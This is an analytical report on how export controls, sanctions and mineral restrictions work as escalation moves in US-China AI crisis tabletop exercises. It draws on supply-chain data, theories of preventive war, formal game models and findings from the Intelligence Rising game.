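# Export controls, sanctions and economic coercion as escalation moves in AI crisis exercises

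## The economic moves and how exercises test them

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which people play officials or organisations facing a scenario. Some of these exercises imagine a crisis between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often when one side is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Exercises define AGI differently, but it generally means AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as people. The players can negotiate, spy, sabotage or fight. They can also use economic coercion, which means restricting trade, technology or finance, or threatening to, to change a rival's behaviour or reduce its power. They usually do this through export controls, which ban the sale of specified goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it.

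Players often use economic measures before any others. They may be trying to pressure a rival without military force or taking the first step toward using it, and they may not know which. To judge which it is, a reader needs to know what the measures do and how an exercise determines outcomes.

### Why AI depends on chips

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from advanced chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by the analyst Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. The paper forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China between 4.6 and 4.8 million. But Harithas thinks national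 totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. He judged that China could already match training runs of about 100,000 chips.

Bradford, Li and Waxman point out in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek claimed to have equalled ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips. This is another reason nobody can say with much confidence how many months of delay a chip ban causes. Exercise designers still have to pick a number, and their choice can make a big difference to the outcome.

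Making an AI chip involves companies in several countries. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design the chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processor and joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. That memory comes from only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. By the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of the cost of a chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC's factories depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines.

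Each of these stages is a supply-chain chokepoint, meaning that one country or a few firms control it and others cannot quickly replace it. Bradford and colleagues cite an estimate that TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced chips that American companies design, and 70% of the chips that China uses. Both countries therefore depend on Taiwan, which China claims as its own. This means a crisis over chips is closely tied to a crisis over territory even before any player makes a move.

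### What China can withhold

China's own chokepoints are in minerals. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and nearly all of their commercial value lies in permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors, data centres and weapons. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy* reports that in 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the finished magnets. China's share of primary production of gallium, a metal used in specialised chips, is even higher, at 99% according to the US Geological Survey data sheet *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Business Standard (2025) reported that China had more than 75% of germanium refining capacity.

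A cut-off would do most of its damage outside the AI laboratories. IEA analysts estimate that if China applied its rare-earth controls in full, $6.5 trillion a year of production in other countries would be at risk, more than $3 trillion of it in the car industry. Gallium matters more to armed forces, since many defence circuits use gallium compounds that have no effective substitute. The metal is worth very little compared with the damage a cut-off would do. All the gallium metal that the United States imported in 2025 cost about $15 million.

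Stockpiles can cushion this weakness cheaply, but removing it would be slow. A stockpile covering a year of magnet materials for every exposed country would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. Existing magnet plants outside China would meet well below 20% of those countries' demand in 2035, even after their owners' planned expansions.

### The moves a player can make

A team playing the White House can use most of its economic measures within a single turn, because American law lets a real president do much the same. Congress has given these powers to the executive branch, and Bradford and colleagues regard the remaining limits on export controls as more political than legal. But an order that an official can sign quickly may take much longer to affect the rival.

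A chip ban stops sales of AI chips to a country, or requires sellers to get licences that officials will normally refuse. It can come without warning. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips for overseas data centres without prior notice or comment, leaving firms with sales under way 90 days to obtain licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A ban takes longer to affect the rival, because chips already delivered keep working and buyers who see a ban coming stock up. One new rule can undo it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

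An equipment ban goes one stage further back, to the machines that make chips. It takes years to have an effect, because factories keep the machines they have, and it needs allies' cooperation. The Netherlands bars ASML from sending China its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and Japan requires licences for 23 categories of equipment, as TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes. These controls leave a gap for older machines. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that toolmakers kept supplying China with large quantities of very capable equipment, and the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes the Chinese chipmaker SMIC using such equipment to approach the frontier. Washington can lift its own part of an equipment ban alone, but only the Dutch and Japanese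 governments can lift theirs.

A government can also extend its controls to goods made abroad. The United States does this through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a licence for foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the rule has two parts, one defining the products and the other the destination, use or buyer. A single American tool among a hundred others in a factory is enough to bring every wafer on the line under the rule. The rule takes legal effect at once, but its practical effect depends on foreign companies checking their customers. China announced its own version in October 2025, for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, and suspended it the next month.

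Blacklisting targets particular firms, as with the US Entity List, which names companies and institutions that may receive specified goods only under licence. Officials can add many names at once (Holland & Knight counted 140 in one rule), and removing a name takes another rule. Avoiding the restrictions can be easier, because the list covers only the parts of a company that it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, sold its Honor business to a state-backed group, after which Honor, which was not on the list, resumed dealings with American suppliers.

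Financial sanctions freeze assets or forbid payments and investment. An American president can impose them after declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Bradford and colleagues describe as a sweeping power over economic transactions. An asset freeze can bind banks the day it is signed, and a later order can lift it, though investors who have left may be slow to return.

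Mineral licensing requires exporters to get approval for shipments, while a mineral ban prohibits them. Licensing can disrupt industry within weeks. After China imposed it on seven heavy rare earths in April 2025, exports fell sharply that month and the next, and some carmakers cut or halted production before licences came through. Banned minerals can still reach the target country. China banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024, yet American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, at a price about 30% higher. Beijing suspended that ban for a year in November 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reported a further suspension of only two months, to 27 January 2027, with the ban on sales to military users still in force. A government can reinstate a control suspended in this way as quickly as it suspended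 it.

### Substitute for force, or step toward it

An economic move is a substitute for force when a player makes it in place of a military one and neither side then turns to force. It is a step toward force when it makes later use of force by either side more likely. Both definitions depend on what happens afterwards, so the sender's intentions alone don't determine which one applies. A president may ban chip exports to avoid a war, but the target government may conclude that it must act now or fall behind for good.

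Escalation is a looser idea. It means an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A blacklist that adds firms from several more countries is escalation if Beijing regards it as significant, even if the dispute later ends in a trade deal.

The sender's purpose does matter in one respect, because it determines what the target can do to get relief. If the sender wants a policy changed, the target can get relief by changing it. Technology denial is economic coercion meant to keep a capability from a rival whether or not the rival changes its policy, so a policy change brings no relief. CSIS describes American chip controls largely in those terms, as a way of raising the cost of competing until China's improvised supply of chips no longer suffices. In practice the distinction isn't fixed, since Washington has also bargained away some of its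 controls.

The target has five possible answers, and a government can give several of them at once:

- It can absorb the loss, living off stockpiles or accepting slower progress.
- It can work around the restriction. Smuggling is one way and redesign is another: Nvidia itself built chips for China that fell just below the American limits. Business Standard (2026) carried a Reuters report that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which would be a workaround on a much grander scale.
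- It can bargain. In July 2025, by the Congressional Research Service account, Washington dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.
- It can retaliate in kind, by economic means. China has used mineral controls and antitrust cases against American companies.
- It can retaliate across domains, with a cyberattack, a blockade or an invasion.

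Only the last response directly moves the conflict beyond economic measures, but the others can also lead to force, and the side that imposed the controls may be the one to use it. If the target finds a way around a chip ban, for example, the state that imposed it may decide that trade rules have failed and try sabotage or an air strike on the data centres it could not keep chips from reaching.

### How an exercise runs

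The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, ran an online game in April 2021 that had most of the usual features of such exercises. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes thirty participants from government, industry and civil society, divided into teams for the United States, China and Taiwan. All three teams received the same opening scenario, in which corrupted code halts production at three TSMC plants, but each had its own objectives. The game had four turns of one year each, covering 2025 to 2029. In each turn, teams chose diplomatic, informational, military, economic or civil actions, and stated the target and intended effect of each. The organisers determined the results using rules they had written, and told the players what had happened before starting the next turn.

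The adjudicator is the person or group that decides what the players' moves lead to. Some exercises call this role the facilitator, moderator or control team. The organisers can also introduce an inject, which is an event that no player caused. In the CNAS game, injects occurred at random between the players' moves.

Seemingly minor design choices can shape what economic weapons achieve in an exercise. The CNAS rules made sanctions more likely to work when teams imposed them together, so a player who learned from that game that allies matter would partly have learned what the designers already believed. The amount of time each turn represents also matters. An equipment ban has time to do damage when each turn is a year, but it is mostly symbolic in an exercise that covers two weeks, which gives a team that needs results before the end a reason to try something else, perhaps force.

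In the CNAS game, a live team played the rival and chose its responses. Other exercises include only one government's advisers and script the rival's conduct. Such an exercise can show whether American advisers prefer a chip ban to a missile strike, but not how China would respond to the ban, because no participant makes China's decisions. A live team provides better evidence of China's response, though its members are still guessing how Beijing would act and don't face the real consequences of their choices. The CNAS evidence also comes from a single run, which CNAS itself treats as one possible future.

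### Player, adjudicator or scenario

Interpreting each result requires knowing whether a player's choice, an adjudicator's ruling or the scenario itself caused the exercise to escalate.

In an invented turn, the American team bans all sales of AI chips to China. The Chinese team stops magnet exports and sends its coast guard to search cargo ships bound for Taiwan. The adjudicator rolls a die and announces that one search has gone wrong and a Taiwanese patrol boat has opened fire. The next turn begins with an inject in which a cyberattack has crippled the largest data centre in the United States and the evidence points to China. The American team orders a missile strike on a Chinese computing site.

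Very little of this sequence supports the claim that the chip ban led to war within two turns. The Chinese players chose the magnet cut-off and the ship searches, and the searches are evidence of cross-domain retaliation, particularly if the players gave the ban as their reason. A die roll decided the shooting, at odds the adjudicator had set, so the shooting reflects the organisers' beliefs about coast guards. The cyberattack was written into the scenario and would have happened even without the chip ban. The missile strike was a player's choice, but the players were responding to the cyberattack, so the strike is weak evidence about chip bans.

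If a script replaced the Chinese team, the ship searches would also become part of the scenario, and the turn would provide no evidence of how a target responds. Even with a live team, the options offered to players matter. If the organisers let the Chinese players choose only between a blockade, a cyberattack and surrender, the decision to blockade would be the players' own only to a limited extent.

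## What theory and formal models predict

Arguments that economic coercion is safer than force mostly concern who gets hurt and whether the sender can reverse the move. Researchers who argue that it leads to force look at the target, especially at whether its position will worsen if it waits. Both arguments can hold for the same chip ban. Most of this work predates the race for AGI and deals with oil, arms or trade in general, though a few researchers have since modeled the contest between the United States and China.

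### Why economic coercion might be safer than force

A chip ban kills no one directly. An air strike on a data centre probably would, and the targeted government would then have to respond to deaths as well as lost computers. But a bloodless measure is easier to order. A president who would never bomb a laboratory might sign a dozen export rules in a year, and the combined provocation could be dangerous even if each rule were a small one.

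A government can also adjust the severity of an economic measure and later reverse it. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to keep a rival from doing something, from compellence, pressure meant to make a rival do something. Compellence often begins with a painful action that stops when the rival complies, so it suits measures the sender can stop. A government can restore an export licence but can't undo a missile strike. Lifting a ban doesn't give the target back the months it lost, though, and in a race those months may matter most. Technology denial also fits Schelling's scheme badly, because the target gains nothing by complying.

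Export bans cost the sender money too, and the political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Economic Statecraft* (1985) that this can be an advantage. A government that gives up its own firms' sales is more believable than one that makes a speech. But a target can read the same ban as proof of resolve or as proof that the sender would rather lose money than fight. Governments also look for cheaper ways to signal. *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking*, an article that draws on interviews, argues that China wrote its economic countermeasures into law to show resolve while limiting the economic cost. If cost makes a signal believable, a signal designed to limit that cost should convince fewer people.

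The last premise is that economic pressure achieves enough to make force unnecessary. The political scientist Robert Pape doubted this in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He re-examined 40 cases that earlier researchers had counted as successes for sanctions and agreed with them on only five. Force, used directly or indirectly, had settled 18 of the others. On that record, a president who bans chip exports should expect to face the original choice again later, with less time left. Baldwin had already argued that sanctions should be judged against the alternatives, so even weak sanctions may be the best option available if the other choice is war.

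McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, formalize this reply. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In their model, a state that fears decline can use sanctions to slow its rival's rise, which removes its own reason to attack. Pape's test of whether the target gave way doesn't apply, because the sender isn't seeking a concession. The sender may end up worse off than it began and still have gained, if the alternative was a war or a steeper decline. This is a better defence of chip controls than anything in Schelling, because it treats denial as the purpose.

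The model comes with a warning about dosage. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* explains that it assumes sanctions which hurt consumption in both countries and shift military power toward the sender. Moderate sanctions then lower the chance of war. Weak ones leave the power shift in place, while very severe ones may push the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take hold. (The Digest calls this a war game, but it is a formal model and no people played it.)

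The historical example is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq, which cut Iran off from Western spare parts. By the end of the war, Iran could fly only 12 of its original 500 helicopters, but it had not attacked the United States to escape the sanctions. However, Iran was already fighting a long war next door, so its restraint is a poor guide to how China would behave. It is also unknown how severe a total chip ban would be.

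### Why it might lead to force

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has made the best-known argument that cutting trade can cause war. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) summarize it in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, a review of his book *Economic Interdependence and War*. In Copeland's account, leaders value trade mainly for what it adds to national power, and they act on the trade they expect in future, which may differ a good deal from current trade. A dependent state that expects good access has a lot to lose from war. If it expects to be cut off, it also expects to decline in peacetime, so war looks better by comparison. Each side may then try to reduce its dependence or secure its supplies, which alarms the other and feeds what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral.

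In this theory, a ban on one model of chip could matter more for what it suggests about next year's rules than for what it withholds. The target's apparent character also matters. The Independent Institute's review of Copeland's later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, describes how a state that seems less rational, or more interested in glory than security, lowers its partner's trade expectations and prompts a harder policy.

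Copeland surveyed 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support for the theory in 86.7% of cases. In the roundtable, Benjamin Fordham of Binghamton University objects that the sample contains only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as that between the United States and Britain after their crisis of 1895–96. This is a serious gap for anyone assessing chip bans, who would need to know how often a government that expects to lose trade does not resort to violence. Fordham also doubts that domestic politics matters as little as Copeland thinks, because it determines who takes part in a government's decision to go to war.

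Other theorists reach a similar conclusion through the commitment problem, which Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. Two states would both gain now from a promise to cooperate later, but they can't make the deal because both know that one of them will want to break it. A rising state, for instance, can't convincingly promise not to use its future strength, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. One kind begins with bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, as advanced chips arguably do. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) adds that less probable but more extreme shifts are the most dangerous, and AGI might be such a shift.

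In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions make the sender less likely to start a preventive war because they slow its decline. But the same sanctions give the target reason to fear its own decline, so a chip ban may remove the sender's motive for preventive war and create one for the target.

There are good reasons to doubt that governments often act on this logic. A target would have to know how far ahead its rival was, which is difficult because laboratories are secretive. No obvious milestone marks the last safe moment to attack. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that large, rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare, and that the weaker side has started most major modern wars.

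Monteiro and Debs therefore built a model in which a weak state may attack even while it is rising. One player, the hegemon, controls the terms on which the other, the challenger, gets resources and trades. In each period:

1. The challenger invests and creates wealth.
2. The hegemon offers to divide that wealth, or declares war.
3. The challenger accepts the offer or fights.
4. If there is peace, the hegemon can still extract something more.

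The challenger knows that its share will depend on its military strength. If it would win a war half the time, it keeps about half of what an extra investment earns, so it invests another dollar only if the total return is at least two dollars. In the paper's notation, it invests until *pπ′(I) = k*, where *p* is its chance of winning a war, *π′(I)* is the extra wealth from one more unit of investment and *k* is the cost of that unit. The winner of a war would keep everything, so it would invest more, until *π′(I) = k*. War breaks out when the future wealth lost through this underinvestment exceeds the two sides' combined cost of fighting.

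Oddly, war is more likely when the challenger is weaker, because a weaker challenger keeps a smaller share, invests less and so loses more by staying at peace. The risk also grows when international institutions do little to stop the hegemon from singling out one country, as chip controls single out China. Monteiro and Debs' main example is Japan's decision to attack the United States after the 1941 oil embargo.

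Their result depends on the assumption that victory ends the dependence, which fits oil better than chips. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, Imperial Japan in Indonesia and Russia in Ukraine wanted resources they could gain by seizing land. A chip factory needs foreign machines, materials and engineers, and would be hard to capture in working order. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, considers Taiwan's chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. Still, a government losing a race might settle for destroying the factories, since its rival depends on them too.

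### A closing window in numbers

In this example, a government is racing a rival to AGI. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about China. Winning is worth 100 to the government and losing is worth 0. It can wait and see who wins, or it can attack now. Attacking is worth 30 after accounting for all the downsides and risks. Waiting is worth the government's chance of winning multiplied by 100, minus the harm from any retaliation.

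| Situation | Chance of winning | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chip ban | 50% | 50 | 30 | Wait |
| Chip ban | 20% | 20 | 30 | Attack |
| Chip ban, answered with mineral controls costing 5 | 40% | 35 | 30 | Retaliate in kind |
| Chip ban that bites only after the race is decided | 50% | 50 | 30 | Wait |

Without retaliation, the target attacks if its chance of winning falls below 30%. A ban that cuts that chance from 50% to 35% does real damage without provoking an attack, but a slightly harsher ban would provoke one. Officials who tighten controls gradually could cross this threshold without noticing, because the last rule would look no different from the ones before it.

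Mineral controls might restore the target's chance by persuading the sender to relax its ban, or by slowing the sender's own laboratories. Either way, the target refrains from attacking here because it can retaliate in kind. If the sender had stockpiled minerals, so that the controls restored the chance only to 30%, retaliating would be worth 25, less than attacking. In this example, a country that protects itself against economic retaliation may make force its rival's best option.

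A late ban changes little because it leaves the target's chance of winning unchanged. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* ties the effectiveness of American controls to whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. But the target acts on its own forecast, so if it wrongly expects a ban to hurt it in time, it may attack over a measure that would have made no difference. The sender gets nothing from a late ban except perhaps a signal of resolve.

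This result is most sensitive to the assumption that losing is worth zero. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the country that comes second a positive payoff, because it can adopt the technology once its rival has built it. If second place is worth 20, waiting under the chip ban is worth 36 (20 from the chance of winning and 16 from the chance of losing), and the target no longer attacks. The prediction that a ban leads to war therefore depends heavily on a belief that the winner takes everything. Organisers who tell players that AGI will bring a decisive advantage largely build that belief into the exercise.

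### Four models of the US-China contest

Some researchers have modelled the contest more fully, with both governments making choices. Their models cover a trade war, chip controls, the AGI race and mineral restrictions.

CSIS's *Beyond the Brink* (2019) models the trade war between Washington and Beijing that began in 2018. Each government weighs what it could get from a deal against the pain of carrying on. Nobody can observe endurance beforehand, so the outcome depends on each government's appetite for risk and on how much pain it thinks the other will endure. The model predicts escalation if both are bold or if both underestimate the other's endurance. Cautious or better-informed governments are more likely to settle early.

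CSIS tested the model in two one-day simulations in spring 2019, each with a different group of American experts, so Americans played both China and the United States. Neither group reached an agreement. The US players steadily raised the pressure, while the China players supported domestic growth, looked for partners and preferred informal retaliation against politically sensitive interests. The China players feared export bans on critical Chinese technology companies more than broad tariffs. Under US pressure, they offered concessions on intellectual property and purchases of goods, which they didn't regard as core issues.

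CSIS concluded that past some threshold, escalation pushes the two economies apart even if neither government wanted that. CSIS excluded military force from the study, so its players' reliance on economic retaliation is not evidence that they preferred it to force.

Woods (2024), in *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, models chip controls as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The United States leads by choosing how strict its controls will be, on a continuous scale, anticipating China's best response. The payoffs include the costs of controls and the security benefits of semiconductor alliances, which are hard to estimate. Woods concludes that the United States can use its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. This conclusion depends partly on the set-up. A leader in such a game generally does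 at least as well as it would if both sides moved at once, and the size of China's losses depends on the cost formulas that Woods chose. A version in which China led, by withholding minerals first, might produce quite different results.

Woods had earlier treated the rivalry as a signalling game, in which one side tries to infer the other's intentions from its moves. In Woods's *When the Chips Are Down* (2023), which shares only its title with the CNAS game, simulated players learned by trial and error which moves earned the highest rewards. This method, a form of Q-learning, meant Woods did not have to assume that governments are perfectly rational. The simulations highlighted the risk that chip policy would undermine existing multilateral governance and split the world's technology into separate systems. However, the simulations had no human players, and what simulated players learn depends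 on the rewards the modeller assigns.

Of the four, only the RAND Corporation's June 2026 paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is about AGI. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

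Repeated play is a surprising item on that list, because game theorists usually expect repetition to help cooperation. A player who cheats can expect to be punished later. That threat is a weaker deterrent if one side might soon win for good, as could happen in a race to AGI.

The last version of Root's model adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI systems whose goals don't match their makers' intentions. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. A chip ban resembles sabotage because it slows a rival but does some harm to both sides, so in the basic model, both governments have a reason to use economic weapons or something like them. There is no reason to expect missile strikes until Root adds preemptive strikes as a further assumption.

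The sabotage result also depends on how Root ranks the payoffs, and a large enough shared danger would change that ranking. Abraham and colleagues find a similar sensitivity to danger in their RAND model, where two identical countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though they may still race.

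The remaining model concerns China's leverage. Nguemgaing, Kannan and colleagues (2025), in *The Strategic Game of Rare Earths*, an analysis for the research institute Resources for the Future, set China against the rest of the world, which they treat as a single player. China either restricts rare-earth exports or keeps selling. The others either invest in their own supply or stay dependent. The payoffs are in words:

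- If China restricts and the others do nothing, prices rise and China profits, on the assumption that buyers can't easily cut their demand.
- If China restricts and the others invest, they pay heavily for new capacity, and China loses both sales and market share.
- If China keeps selling and the others invest anyway, they gain diversity at a cost and China loses market share.
- If neither side changes course, trade carries on and dependence grows.

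Nguemgaing and colleagues conclude that in a game played once, the only stable outcome is the status quo. Their payoffs don't fully support this, since China gains by restricting exports if the other players don't change their strategies. The conclusion holds only if China expects them to respond by investing and gives enough weight to the losses that would follow. Building mines, refineries and magnet plants takes years, so a Chinese government focused on the short term might accept those losses.

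Their argument about timing is more convincing. A long restriction keeps prices high, which funds new plants abroad and eventually leaves Chinese refineries underused. A short one hurts buyers and gives China bargaining power, but prices fall before the new projects become profitable. Investors hold back because they fear that drop in prices. The US Department of Defense had to guarantee one magnet producer $110 a kilogram for ten years, about $50 above the market price. But China can't keep imposing short restrictions indefinitely, because buyers who expect another one may invest whatever the cost. As in the CSIS study, no player in this model can use force, so it can explain why China might lift a mineral ban but can't predict whether the ban would prevent or provoke a war.

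### Why a chokepoint loses value as it is used

Economic weapons generally become weaker with use, and the rare-earth model is one case of this. Every cut-off shows buyers that they depend on an unreliable supplier, and the resulting higher prices help pay for alternatives. Nguemgaing and colleagues borrow the phrase "one-shot bazooka" to describe China's mineral controls. CSIS's threshold works similarly, because companies and governments remember a trade conflict even after a deal and keep reducing their exposure.

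In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that control over chips gives more lasting leverage than control over rare earths. Rare earth refining methods are decades old, and other countries can copy them once prices justify it. Chip technology keeps advancing, so a rival that catches up with one generation is still behind the next. American firms also use revenue from selling permitted, weaker chips to China to develop better ones. By this account, the United States can keep renewing its leverage as long as its allies keep cooperating.

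That is a large proviso. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western group that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Conditions favoured allied cooperation more then than they do now, and China is better than the Soviet Union was at getting round controls. The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) adds that the controls give China an incentive to develop its own technology. The prototype lithography machine in Shenzhen suggests that restricting chips loses force over time, though Camba may be right that it does so more slowly than restricting minerals.

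A government that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to impose a ban early and on a large scale. It also has a reason to threaten a ban without imposing it, since a threat uses up less leverage. Once both countries have found other suppliers, they have less trade to lose in a war and fewer economic moves to try before military ones.

Players in an exercise that covers only a few weeks can use every economic weapon they have without living to see it stop working.

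## AI race games with a live opponent

In the formal models, a government's payoffs determine how it responds to a chip ban. In a game with a live opponent, the people playing China choose how to respond, and they may do something the organisers never thought of. We can learn something from their choices about how a target might respond, provided that somebody recorded what they did and why.

Much of the published evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that grew out of free-form role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons come from three facilitators, who had also helped design the game.

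### How Intelligence Rising works

A standard game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players and, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, take four to five hours. Players write their policy moves in their own words rather than picking them from a list, so a team can ban chip exports, sanction a company or invade an island.

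A chip ban would go through a turn like this:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and divides its AI research effort among projects. It can keep either part secret. The American team uses one of its actions to ban chip sales to China.
3. The facilitator resolves all the actions at once, using the teams' scores, dice and personal judgement, and narrates the results.
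4. The China team answers the ban with its own actions in the next turn.

A turn lasts two years, so a China team that had no warning of the ban waits two simulated years to respond, while a real government could respond within days. The delay makes a panicked exchange of moves less likely, but it also gives the ban plenty of time to do damage. Each team has only two actions per turn, so an American team that bans chips has one left for everything else.

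Every team has scores for soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, which the facilitator uses to decide whether actions succeed. The game has no score for economic power and no specific rule for chip bans, so the facilitator has to judge how far a ban reduces the other side's AI research capacity, a single number that combines researchers, data and compute. Compute became so contentious that the designers built a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request.

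Teams do research to move up a technology tree with two branches. One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which includes AGI. New technology also causes harms, and players can use actions to reduce them. When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

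The facilitator also keeps a score for global stability. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, it starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. They attribute the drop mainly to unaddressed harms from AI and to hostile moves between the United States and China. A chip ban is only one of many hostile moves, so we can learn very little about bans from a low score late in the game.

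The standard game mostly leaves out allies. It has no Dutch, Japanese or Taiwanese team because, in early free-form games, the designers found that players who neither did advanced AI research nor governed it had few moves and little effect on the outcome. An American player can therefore announce an equipment ban without persuading anyone who makes the equipment, unless the facilitator decides that the allies object. CoCom's history suggests that keeping allies' cooperation may be the hardest part of a real ban.

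### What slowed AI and what led to force

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that interruptions to the supply of compute tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and that they bred instability and mistrust. Of their findings, this one bears most directly on chip bans, although their example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's semiconductor exports. In that example, American companies fall behind in research, and the American team responds in a way that lowers global stability, but the escalation stays contained.

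A blockade, unlike an export ban, is a use of military power. It can also stop every new chip from leaving Taiwan, while a ban leaves room for smuggling, redesign and stockpiling. If blockades only slowed AI, a ban would presumably slow it less. The mistrust is harder to generalize from blockades to bans, because an American team facing warships around Taiwan has more reason for alarm than a Chinese team reading a new licensing rule.

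Targets in the game could respond to a shortage peacefully. All the teams tried to build up the resources behind AI, and in one of the facilitators' examples, China invests in its own semiconductor manufacturing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was also among the most common events in all the games, and governments used cyber operations for espionage from the early turns. Many players seemed to feel that a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military attack.

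This complicates the idea that players use economic weapons first. In Intelligence Rising, hacking is available from the first turn, can remain secret and has its own score. A chip ban is almost necessarily public, and the facilitator has to improvise its effect. A team that wants to catch up with a rival or slow it down therefore has good reasons to hack before considering trade restrictions. If players had an economic score and no cyber score, they might turn to trade restrictions first.

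Players usually resorted to military force late in a game. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the top of the technology tree. That side was sometimes China with its technology company and sometimes the United States with one of its own. Some attacks were cyber operations, others were military, and in a few games the players used nuclear weapons. This fits the argument that a state is more likely to attack when it is running out of time to stop a rival. Mazarr also notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

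But China's window to act can close even without a chip ban. In games where both governments mostly stayed out of AI development, American companies tended to pull ahead of Chinese ones, and their lead sometimes prompted a violent response from China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest several reasons, one being that the leading companies were neglecting safety, so a state might attack because it thought the technology was dangerous to everyone. A ban that slowed China would widen the American lead and could add to the existing risk of an attack.

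A promise about what the winner would do did seem to help. The facilitators came to regard an agreement protecting each country's autonomy as critical to a good outcome, because without one the side that was behind could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence. Such agreements were hard to reach. Talks that began late in the game usually failed, and in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually cheated. A team can offer to lift a chip ban in negotiations like these, but lifting it wouldn't remove the fear that drove the late attacks.

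American elections made promises even less reliable. A dice roll decides an election every second turn, and a new president often abandons the previous strategy. A China team that makes a concession in exchange for chips can't be sure the next president will sell them.

### How often compute led China to Taiwan

In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and seized TSMC's plants. American and other Western companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. China could also gain chips if it got the captured plants running again. The facilitator decides whether that happens, and a generous ruling would make invasion far more attractive than it probably is in reality.

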